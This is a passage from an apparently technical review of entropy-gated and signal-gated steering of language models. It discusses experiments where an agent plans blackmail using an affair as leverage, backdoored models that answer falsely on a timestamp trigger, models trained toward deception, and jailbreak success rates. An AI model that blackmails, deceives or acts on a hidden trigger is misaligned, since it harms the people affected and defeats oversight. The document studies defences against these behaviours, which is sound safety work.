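The sampling settings can also make the model look more committed in such an experiment than its original probabilities imply. The experimenters used a temperature of 0.7, which lowers the probability of a sole alternative token from 1% to 0.14%, and then nucleus sampling at 95%, which removes that token altogether. A hundred continuations are too few to measure extreme confidence. If all of them end in blackmail, the true rate could still be about 97%, or it could be 99.99%. Lowering the rate to 50% would take a log-odds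 shift of 3.5 in the first case and 9.2 in the second.

Some undesirable outcomes have no single turning point. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They selected 40 questions where the hint made that answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they chose a reasoning text that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint, kept the first part of the reasoning, and had the model continue from there 100 times.

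The model gave the hinted answer more often as more of the reasoning was kept, and the rise was usually gradual. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices, including how often the model reconsidered. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the hint was present. Steering at one forking token would do little against this gradual influence. Small pushes throughout the reasoning might work better, since the outcome was still open at most points.

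### Committed and persistent failures

Resampling every sentence takes a lot of computation. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) tried to identify early commitment from the token-level uncertainty in a single response. They collected answers to mathematics, science and coding questions from models including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several sizes of Qwen3.5. For each model and benchmark pair, they trained a simple classifier to predict wrong answers from measures such as entropy, using either the start of the reasoning or all of it.

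In 14 of 23 combinations, some opening stretch of the text predicted failure better than the full text. Thoria and colleagues call these committed failures, in which the model settles on a wrong approach early and the later tokens add mostly noise. In the other nine, the full text predicted failure best or about as well as any opening stretch. The researchers call these persistent failures because the uncertainty keeps building throughout.

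The evidence for the distinction is modest. All 14 members of the committed group have an early advantage because the group is defined by having one. Choosing the best of several opening lengths also makes an advantage easier to find by chance. The average advantage was 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only a few combinations had a clear advantage on their own.

Thoria and colleagues argue that resampling can miss committed failures, because a model may give the same wrong answer every time. They tested resampling on difficult science questions with three models, one of them from the committed group, and drew 15 answers to each question. Disagreement among the answers predicted failure with a score of about 0.78, compared with about 0.42 for token-level uncertainty in a single answer. So even in the model from the committed group, many wrong answers must have been less stable than correct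 ones. Combining the two measures raised the score by 0.026 to 0.045, but the sample was too small to be sure of the gain.

When a model gives the same wrong answer every time, resampling correctly measures high outcome-level confidence but doesn't show whether the answer is wrong. This problem is less serious for openly harmful behaviour, because a judge can recognise blackmail in a single response, but it remains for deception, where a lie told consistently can look like the truth. How harmful behaviour divides between the two types is unknown, because Thoria and colleagues studied only ordinary errors.

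### Three kinds of misbehaviour

The evidence suggests that an aligned model under attack has low or moderate confidence in the harmful answer. Before the extra training, the models in *Safety Instincts* resisted between 83% and 96% of jailbreak attempts, averaged over 20 kinds of attack. Some attacks succeeded far more often. The existing defences that Shen and colleagues used for comparison stopped between 16% and 100% of attempts by an attack that searches at random for effective wording.

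If a model had a 16% chance of refusing on every prompt, a shift of 1.7 in log-odds would raise that chance to 50%. But the 16% figure is also an average over prompts, and none of these experiments reports resampling the responses to each attack prompt separately.

When someone has trained misbehaviour into a model, the model's confidence seems to depend on how narrow the training was. A model that has memorised a string is close to certain of every token in it. The backdoored models were less confident in the wording of their false answers, but they could still give false answers very reliably. With a timestamp as the trigger, Llama-3.3-70B answered 193 of 200 questions wrongly. If its chance of answering wrongly was the same for every question, a logit shift of 3.3 would make a correct answer as likely as a wrong one.

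The outcome is less certain for training that causes broad misbehaviour. The Llama model that Herbster and colleagues trained on risky financial advice gave misaligned answers to fewer than half of the general questions. In *Confidently Deceptive*, the Qwen model trained on unethical choices had to predict which of two of its own responses it would be more likely to write. It picked the deceptive one 48% of the time on the ethical dilemmas and 74% of the time on a deception benchmark, up from 9% and 31% before training. These figures count the model's predictions, not what it went on to write. No experiment here measured a model trained to pursue a hidden goal by any available means, which would be the most important case for safety.

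An agent's confidence probably changes as it reasons its way to a harmful plan. The model may be undecided when it first considers using the affair as leverage and almost certain by the time it writes the email. *Thought Branches* supports steering while the plan is forming and continuing to steer afterwards in case the plan returns. The paper did not measure entropy at the planning sentences, so it is unknown whether a rule that steers only at uncertain tokens would act there. It is also unknown how large an addition to the logits would be needed to stop the blackmail once the model had adopted the plan.

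## Whether steering should be stronger or weaker where the model is confident

Most recent designs, including Sparse Inference-time Alignment and *Nudging*, steer mainly at steps where the model is uncertain. Reversing a confident choice takes a larger addition to the logits than reversing an uncertain one, which might seem to call for stronger steering where the model is confident.

The main argument for weaker steering where the model is confident is that models are confident at most steps, so side effects add up there. Suppose the favoured token has a probability of 99% at each of 100 steps. Without steering, the model picks a different token about once. Adding 2 to the logits of all the alternatives raises the chance of a different token to 7% at each step, so the model picks one about seven times. Steering this weak can't reliably reverse any one choice, but it still changes the text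 in about six more places, most of which needed no change.

### How a gate works

An entropy gate switches steering on or off at each token. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Hesitation Has a Geometry*, use one in a method called HEST, which steers models as they solve mathematics problems. For their smallest model, the rule has a threshold of 1 nat:

1. The model computes its next-token probabilities as usual, and the program calculates their entropy H.
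2. If H is 1 nat or less, the program takes the most probable token.
3. If H is above 1 nat, the program changes the hidden state at one middle layer, reruns the later layers for that position, and takes the most probable token from the new distribution.

An entropy of H nats is the entropy of a choice among e^H equally likely tokens, so a threshold of 1 nat corresponds to about 2.7 tokens. If the model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is only 0.69 nats, so the gate stays closed even though the model favours neither token.

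A margin gate does not have this problem. It uses the margin between the two highest next-token probabilities. The gate in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) opens when the margin falls below 0.3 and closes when it rises above 0.7. Between those values, the gate stays as it was at the previous step. The table applies both rules to four invented distributions.

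| Next-token probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Entropy gate at 1 nat | Margin | Margin gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tokens at 50% | 0.69 | closed | 0 | open |
| One at 55%, nine sharing the rest | 1.68 | open | 0.50 | unchanged |
| One at 78%, nine sharing the rest | 1.01 | open | 0.76 | closed |
| One at 99%, one at 1% | 0.06 | closed | 0.98 | closed |

The two gates give different results for the first and third rows. A small push can decide between "yes" and "no" at 50% each, but the entropy gate stays closed there. It opens for the token at 78%, although that token is already far more likely than any alternative. Both gates stay closed for the 99% choice.

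Another option is to set the threshold as a percentile. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance*, do this in SPS, which helps a reasoning model find a correct solution within a few attempts. Before each new step of reasoning, the program measures the entropy of the step's first token. It steers only if this is above the 80th percentile for such tokens in a set of practice solutions. The strength then depends on the percentile rank r, written as a fraction:

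strength = 0.5 + 0.5 × (r − 0.8) / 0.2

Steering strength is therefore 0.5 just above the threshold, 0.75 at the 90th percentile and 1 at the top. Once steering begins, the program adds the same vector at every token until the reasoning step ends. SPS avoids starting to steer where the model is confident, but it may still steer many later tokens that the model is confident about.

### What gates add to constant steering

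HEST takes its steering direction from a small network that Zhang and colleagues trained to rank hidden states by next-token entropy, without labels for correct answers. The network maps the hidden states into a curved space, where confident states tend to lie closer to a particular point on the boundary. When the model is uncertain about the next token, HEST moves the state a fixed distance towards that point.

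HEST was tested on three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of mathematics problems. It raised average accuracy in all six combinations, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, although it steered only about 1% to 3% of the tokens in a typical solution. A difference-of-means vector added at every token lowered accuracy in all six, by 0.4 to 6.6 points. This vector also had a different direction from HEST's and, where its size was measured, was about five times as large, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the gate.

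A better comparison kept HEST's direction and step size fixed and varied only where the program steered. On 500 problems, the smallest model solved nine more (1.8 points) with steering at uncertain tokens, one fewer (0.2 points) with steering at every token, and two fewer (0.4 points) with steering at the start of each reasoning step. These results come from one model and one trained network. With a step size chosen on separate problems, the same model gained only 0.5 points on average across three networks, so the 1.8-point gain is probably partly due to chance.

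The gate improved accuracy only when combined with a useful direction. With the same gate and similar step sizes, HEST's own direction raised average accuracy by 0.64 points, while random directions lowered it by 0.07, a fixed direction by 0.22 and the reverse of HEST's direction by 0.53. Steering only at uncertain tokens seems to have limited the damage from poor directions.

The gate also allowed much stronger pushes. At twenty times the chosen step size, the change was nearly half as large as the hidden state, and it replaced the most probable token at 39% of uncertain positions. The smallest model still solved 402 of 500 practice problems, compared with 416 at the chosen step size. Positions where the model was confident from the start received no direct push at either step size, so the result provides little evidence about whether steering can override confident predictions.

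The margin gate has stronger evidence. Jung and colleagues studied vision-language models, which take both images and text and sometimes change their answer when an image changes slightly. On science questions, small changes in brightness altered 9.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 21.7% of Claude Opus 4.8's. Their steering method, FlipDir, needs access to a model's activations, so they tested it on the open models Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B. FlipDir finds the eight directions that best summarise how activations change when an altered image changes the answer, then weakens the hidden state's component along those directions during generation.

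To see where such changes begin, Jung and colleagues compared the tokens the models preferred with the original images and with the altered ones. The margin was below 0.3 at 93.0% of the tokens where the preferences differed, compared with 11.7% of the others. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, as it is with disagreements between base and aligned models.

Comparing steering with and without the gate is a more direct test. Jung and colleagues measured how often steering restored answers that altering the image had changed, how often it preserved answers on original images, and how often it preserved answers that altering the image had not changed. They combined the three rates in a harmonic mean, which falls sharply if any one of them is low. The gate raised this score by 1.5 to 9.0 points in six comparisons. It also raised each of the three rates, so steering at every step was worse than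 gated steering at both restoring original answers and preserving stable ones.

Even with the gate, FlipDir restored only 44% to 67% of the changed answers across 18 settings. Jung and colleagues do not report how many of the failures involved steps where the gate was closed. They also counted a return to the original answer as a success even when that answer was wrong, so the results measure stability rather than accuracy.

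SPS made larger gains. With Qwen3-8B, it raised the average share of mathematics problems solved at least once in four attempts from 75.2% without steering to 81.9%. The best competing method reached 79.0%. The evidence for SPS's gate is less direct, however, because none of the competing methods applied the same steering at constant strength everywhere.

Zhang and colleagues removed parts of SPS one at a time. One version had no gate, so it steered at the start of every reasoning step, but it still varied the strength with entropy. Another kept the gate but used a fixed strength. Both did worse than the full method. The largest loss, up to 5% of the original score, came from choosing vectors that did not suit the current state of the reasoning. As in HEST, the choice of direction mattered more than the gate.

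Entropy can also control how a steering method calculates its change to the logits. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues, 2026) introduces EntRGi, a method for models that generate text by filling in blanks. In each round, EntRGi adjusts the logits at every blank in the direction that should raise a reward model's rating. Finding that direction requires an input that can vary continuously, but the reward model has learned to rate texts made of definite tokens.

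EntRGi represents each blank by a mixture of one sampled token and the average of all possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities. The share given to the sampled token is

w = H / ln K

where K is the size of the vocabulary. The largest possible entropy, ln K, is about 11 nats for the model they analysed. A blank with an entropy of 1.1 nats is therefore 10% sampled token and 90% average. A confident blank is almost all average, which is safe because the average then lies close to a real token.

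With one text-diffusion model at a temperature of 0.7, EntRGi's best responses had average rewards of 3.91, 2.44 and 5.70 on three sets of prompts. Always using the sampled token gave 3.62, 1.87 and 5.11, and always using the average gave 3.95, 2.30 and 5.45. Every method adjusted the logits at all the blanks, so these comparisons test whether the mixture should depend on entropy, but not whether steering should skip confident positions.

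This kind of guidance may be weak where the model is confident, even without a gate. Changing a logit there barely moves the average, so a plain gradient step tends to be small.

### Gates that use other signals

Confidence does not show whether a token is harmful or wrong, so some methods use a more specific signal to determine when to steer. *Steer Where It Matters* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents TLVS, a method meant to stop vision-language models from describing objects that are not in the picture. TLVS runs the model with and without the image at every step and measures the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions. The steering strength rises smoothly with this divergence, from 0 to a maximum of 1.5.

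With their settings, a token with average sensitivity to the image gets a strength of 0.14. Suppose the model gives "dog" a probability of 99% with the image and 50% without it, and one other word has the remaining probability in both cases. The divergence between the two distributions is 0.64 nats, which gives a strength of 0.61, about four times that of the average token. The entropy with the image is only 0.06 nats, so a gate that steers only when entropy is high would skip this token.

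TLVS also has an optional cap that limits steering strength when the model is confident, as measured by entropy or the margin between the top two tokens. The cap would reduce the push on "dog". Zhang and colleagues designed it to keep strong steering from disrupting confident steps. They do not report a comparison of TLVS with and without the cap, so its separate effect is unknown.

The table compares the full adaptive rule with a constant strength, using the same vectors. It shows the share of image descriptions that mentioned something absent from the image, and the share of the objects present that the descriptions covered.

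| Model and steering | Descriptions with an invented item | Objects covered |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, none | 36.4% | 50.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, constant | 28.1% | 44.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, adaptive | 19.7% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, none | 29.0% | 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, constant | 20.0% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, adaptive | 16.7% | 51.2% |

With constant steering, the output contained fewer invented objects but also left out some real ones. Adaptive steering reduced invention further and restored most or all of the missing real objects. Running the model a second time roughly doubled the time per token.

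Sensitivity to the image can also miss some invented objects. If a model mentions a fork because kitchens usually have forks, it may give the word the same high probability with or without the image. The divergence is then close to zero and TLVS hardly steers. This cannot be true of all invented objects, because on average they received stronger steering than real ones.

Other gates respond to the unwanted behaviour itself. DSAS (Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering) adjusts the strength of an existing steering method according to whether it detects that behaviour in the activations. Zhang and colleagues, reviewing methods related to HEST, describe one that rotates activations only when a score for the undesired direction passes a threshold. Another goes back and regenerates text when a classifier trained on labelled examples detects a deviation. Target projection works on the same principle,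 since it changed only tokens on the dishonest side of a threshold.

Such a gate can open while the model is confident, provided the behaviour is recognisable in the activations. Unlike an entropy gate, it needs labelled or contrasting examples of that behaviour. It can also steer the wrong text, as target projection did when ordinary exam questions fell near Llama's honesty threshold.

### Acting when entropy is low

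Suh, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *EnSToM*, steer more strongly when entropy is low, but the entropy they use is not the model's confidence in its next token. Their aim is to make a customer-service chatbot refuse questions unrelated to its job. They take logits from layer 16 of Llama-2-7B-Chat and average the entropy over the first two tokens of a reply. At this layer, off-topic questions tend to produce lower entropy than relevant ones. The steering strength, set once per reply, is

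1.5 / (1 + exp(5 × (H − 7.5)))

The steering strength is 1.39 at an entropy of 7 nats and 0.11 at 8 nats. Three layers later the pattern reverses. Off-topic questions have higher entropy there, and a version that uses layer 19 has to steer more when entropy is high. Entropy is therefore a rough topic detector, and the result does not support a general rule that confident models need stronger steering.

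Suh and colleagues tested the scaling against the same vector at a constant strength of 1.5. The table gives results for banking conversations.

| Steering | Off-topic questions refused | Relevant questions answered | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 94% | 61% |
| Constant strength | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Scaled, vector added at layer 16 | 71% | 90% | 80% |
| Scaled, vector added at layer 15 | 81% | 75% | 78% |

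The setting with the best average refused fewer off-topic questions than constant steering did. Adding the vector one layer earlier improved on constant steering by about one point on refusals and five on relevant questions. A developer who cared mainly about refusals would prefer the earlier layer despite its lower average.

A detector for when to steer is useful only if the steering itself works. In a separate test with jailbreak prompts, entropy at one layer of another model, Ministral-8B, distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but the refusal vectors were ineffective by themselves, so better timing would not have solved the problem.

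Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, argue more directly for intervening when a model is confident. They sorted passages of models' reasoning by whether they question the request, refuse it, help with harm or do none of these. Self-questioning passages, such as "Wait, let me think again", were common before safe answers and almost absent before unsafe ones. Average entropy was 1.296 nats just before a self-questioning passage and 1.473 before other text.

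Kim and colleagues interpret low entropy as a sign that the model has locked in a decision, so they think a safety reminder is most needed there. Their method, SafeRemind, checks the entropy of the next token at the end of each line of reasoning. When the entropy is below a threshold, SafeRemind inserts a randomly chosen reminder, up to a set number of times, and the model continues from the altered text. SafeRemind adds nothing to the logits and inserts the reminder regardless of the probability the model gave it.

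The table shows the share of answers to harmful requests that a separate safety classifier judged safe. SafeChain retrains the model on safe reasoning. SafeInfer strengthens activations linked to safety and subtracts the logits of a model trained to be unsafe.

| Model and test set | No defence | SafeInfer | SafeChain | SafeRemind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, JailBreakBench | 53.0% | 66.0% | 74.0% | 90.0% |
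| DeepSeek-R1 7B, HarmBench | 45.0% | 62.5% | 70.0% | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, JailBreakBench | 67.0% | 78.0% | 83.0% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, HarmBench | 57.5% | 64.5% | 75.0% | 95.0% |

The largest gain in safe answers was from 45.0% to 90.5%, a shift of about 2.5 in log-odds. Inserting a few sentences achieved more than SafeInfer's steering of activations and logits, although SafeInfer was designed for models that do not write out their reasoning.

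These comparisons do not separate the effect of the reminders' timing from the effect of their content. A reminder at an uncertain moment might have worked as well, and the entropy measurements are only weak evidence against this. The two averages differ by only 0.18 nats and both are above 1 nat, so a gate set at 1 nat would often be open before either kind of passage.

The entropy may also be low simply because self-questioning often opens with a stock word such as "Wait". If Kim and colleagues measured entropy at the first token of the passage, as SafeRemind's rule does, a low value could mean that the model was sure it would reconsider. Resampling the reasoning from those points would show whether the final decision was already settled.

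The reminders may not succeed with a model that has committed to a plan. In the blackmail experiments, sentences written by hand or taken from other contexts changed the model's immediate plan more often than they changed the outcome. A reminder about safety rules may matter more when the model is answering a harmful request than when it is pursuing a goal of its own.

### Confident errors and average scores

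A model can be certain of a wrong answer even when it has the knowledge to answer correctly. *HACK* (2025), which classifies hallucinations by the model's knowledge and certainty, found that models were highly certain in between 9% and 43% of the errors they made despite having this knowledge. Some methods for reducing hallucinations performed well on average but failed disproportionately on these cases. *HACK* also used activation steering to check how it had separated errors made with the relevant knowledge from those made without it, since steering relies on the model having that knowledge.

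An entropy gate will leave a confident error in place if confidence means low entropy at the token that decides the answer. Steering an earlier, uncertain token might still avoid the error. But if every likely wording leads to the same wrong answer, steering earlier tokens will change little besides the wording.

In HEST's tests on 5,000 mathematics problems, nearly a third of the smallest model's errors without steering were in solutions with few uncertain tokens. The unsteered solution had ten or fewer uncertain tokens in 73% of the problems. The model solved 89.7% of these, which leaves about 375 wrong answers, and steering reduced that number by about 19. Across all 5,000 problems, steering raised the model's accuracy from 75.8% to 76.8%, correcting 134 answers and making 86 correct ones wrong.

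Zhang and colleagues emphasise that accuracy rose more on problems with more uncertain tokens. It rose by 0.5 points on problems with ten or fewer, 2.3 points on those with 11 to 24, and 1.8 points on those with at least 25. However, the problems with more uncertain tokens also had many more wrong answers to correct. As a share of those wrong answers, the net improvement was about 5%, 4% and 2% respectively. The results therefore do not show that errors with many uncertain tokens were easier to correct. They also do not show how confident the model was in its wrong answers, because measuring that would require solving each problem repeatedly.

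Gated steering can score better on average than constant steering even when it corrects none of the most serious errors. In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 prompts and makes 200 errors, 30 of them with high confidence. Constant steering corrects half of all the errors but makes 60 correct answers wrong. Gated steering corrects half of the uncertain errors and none of the confident ones, and makes only 10 correct answers wrong.

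| Steering | Uncertain errors left | Confident errors left | Correct answers spoiled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 170 | 30 | 0 | 80.0% |
| Constant | 85 | 15 | 60 | 84.0% |
| Gated | 85 | 30 | 10 | 87.5% |

The gate has the best accuracy but leaves twice as many confident errors as constant steering. It spoils 50 fewer correct answers and leaves 15 more confident errors, so constant steering is better if a confident error does more than 3.3 times as much harm as a spoiled answer. On a mathematics benchmark the two may be equally harmful, but a deliberate deception is likely to be much worse than a clumsy answer.

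The benchmark may also contain no confident failures of the relevant kind, such as deception or sabotage. HEST, SPS and FlipDir steered ordinary models on reasoning or image questions, not models trained to deceive or sabotage. Even on suitable prompts, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 responses has only about a 5% chance of appearing in a test of 500 responses, so a gate that skipped every such failure would usually score the same as one that prevented them all.
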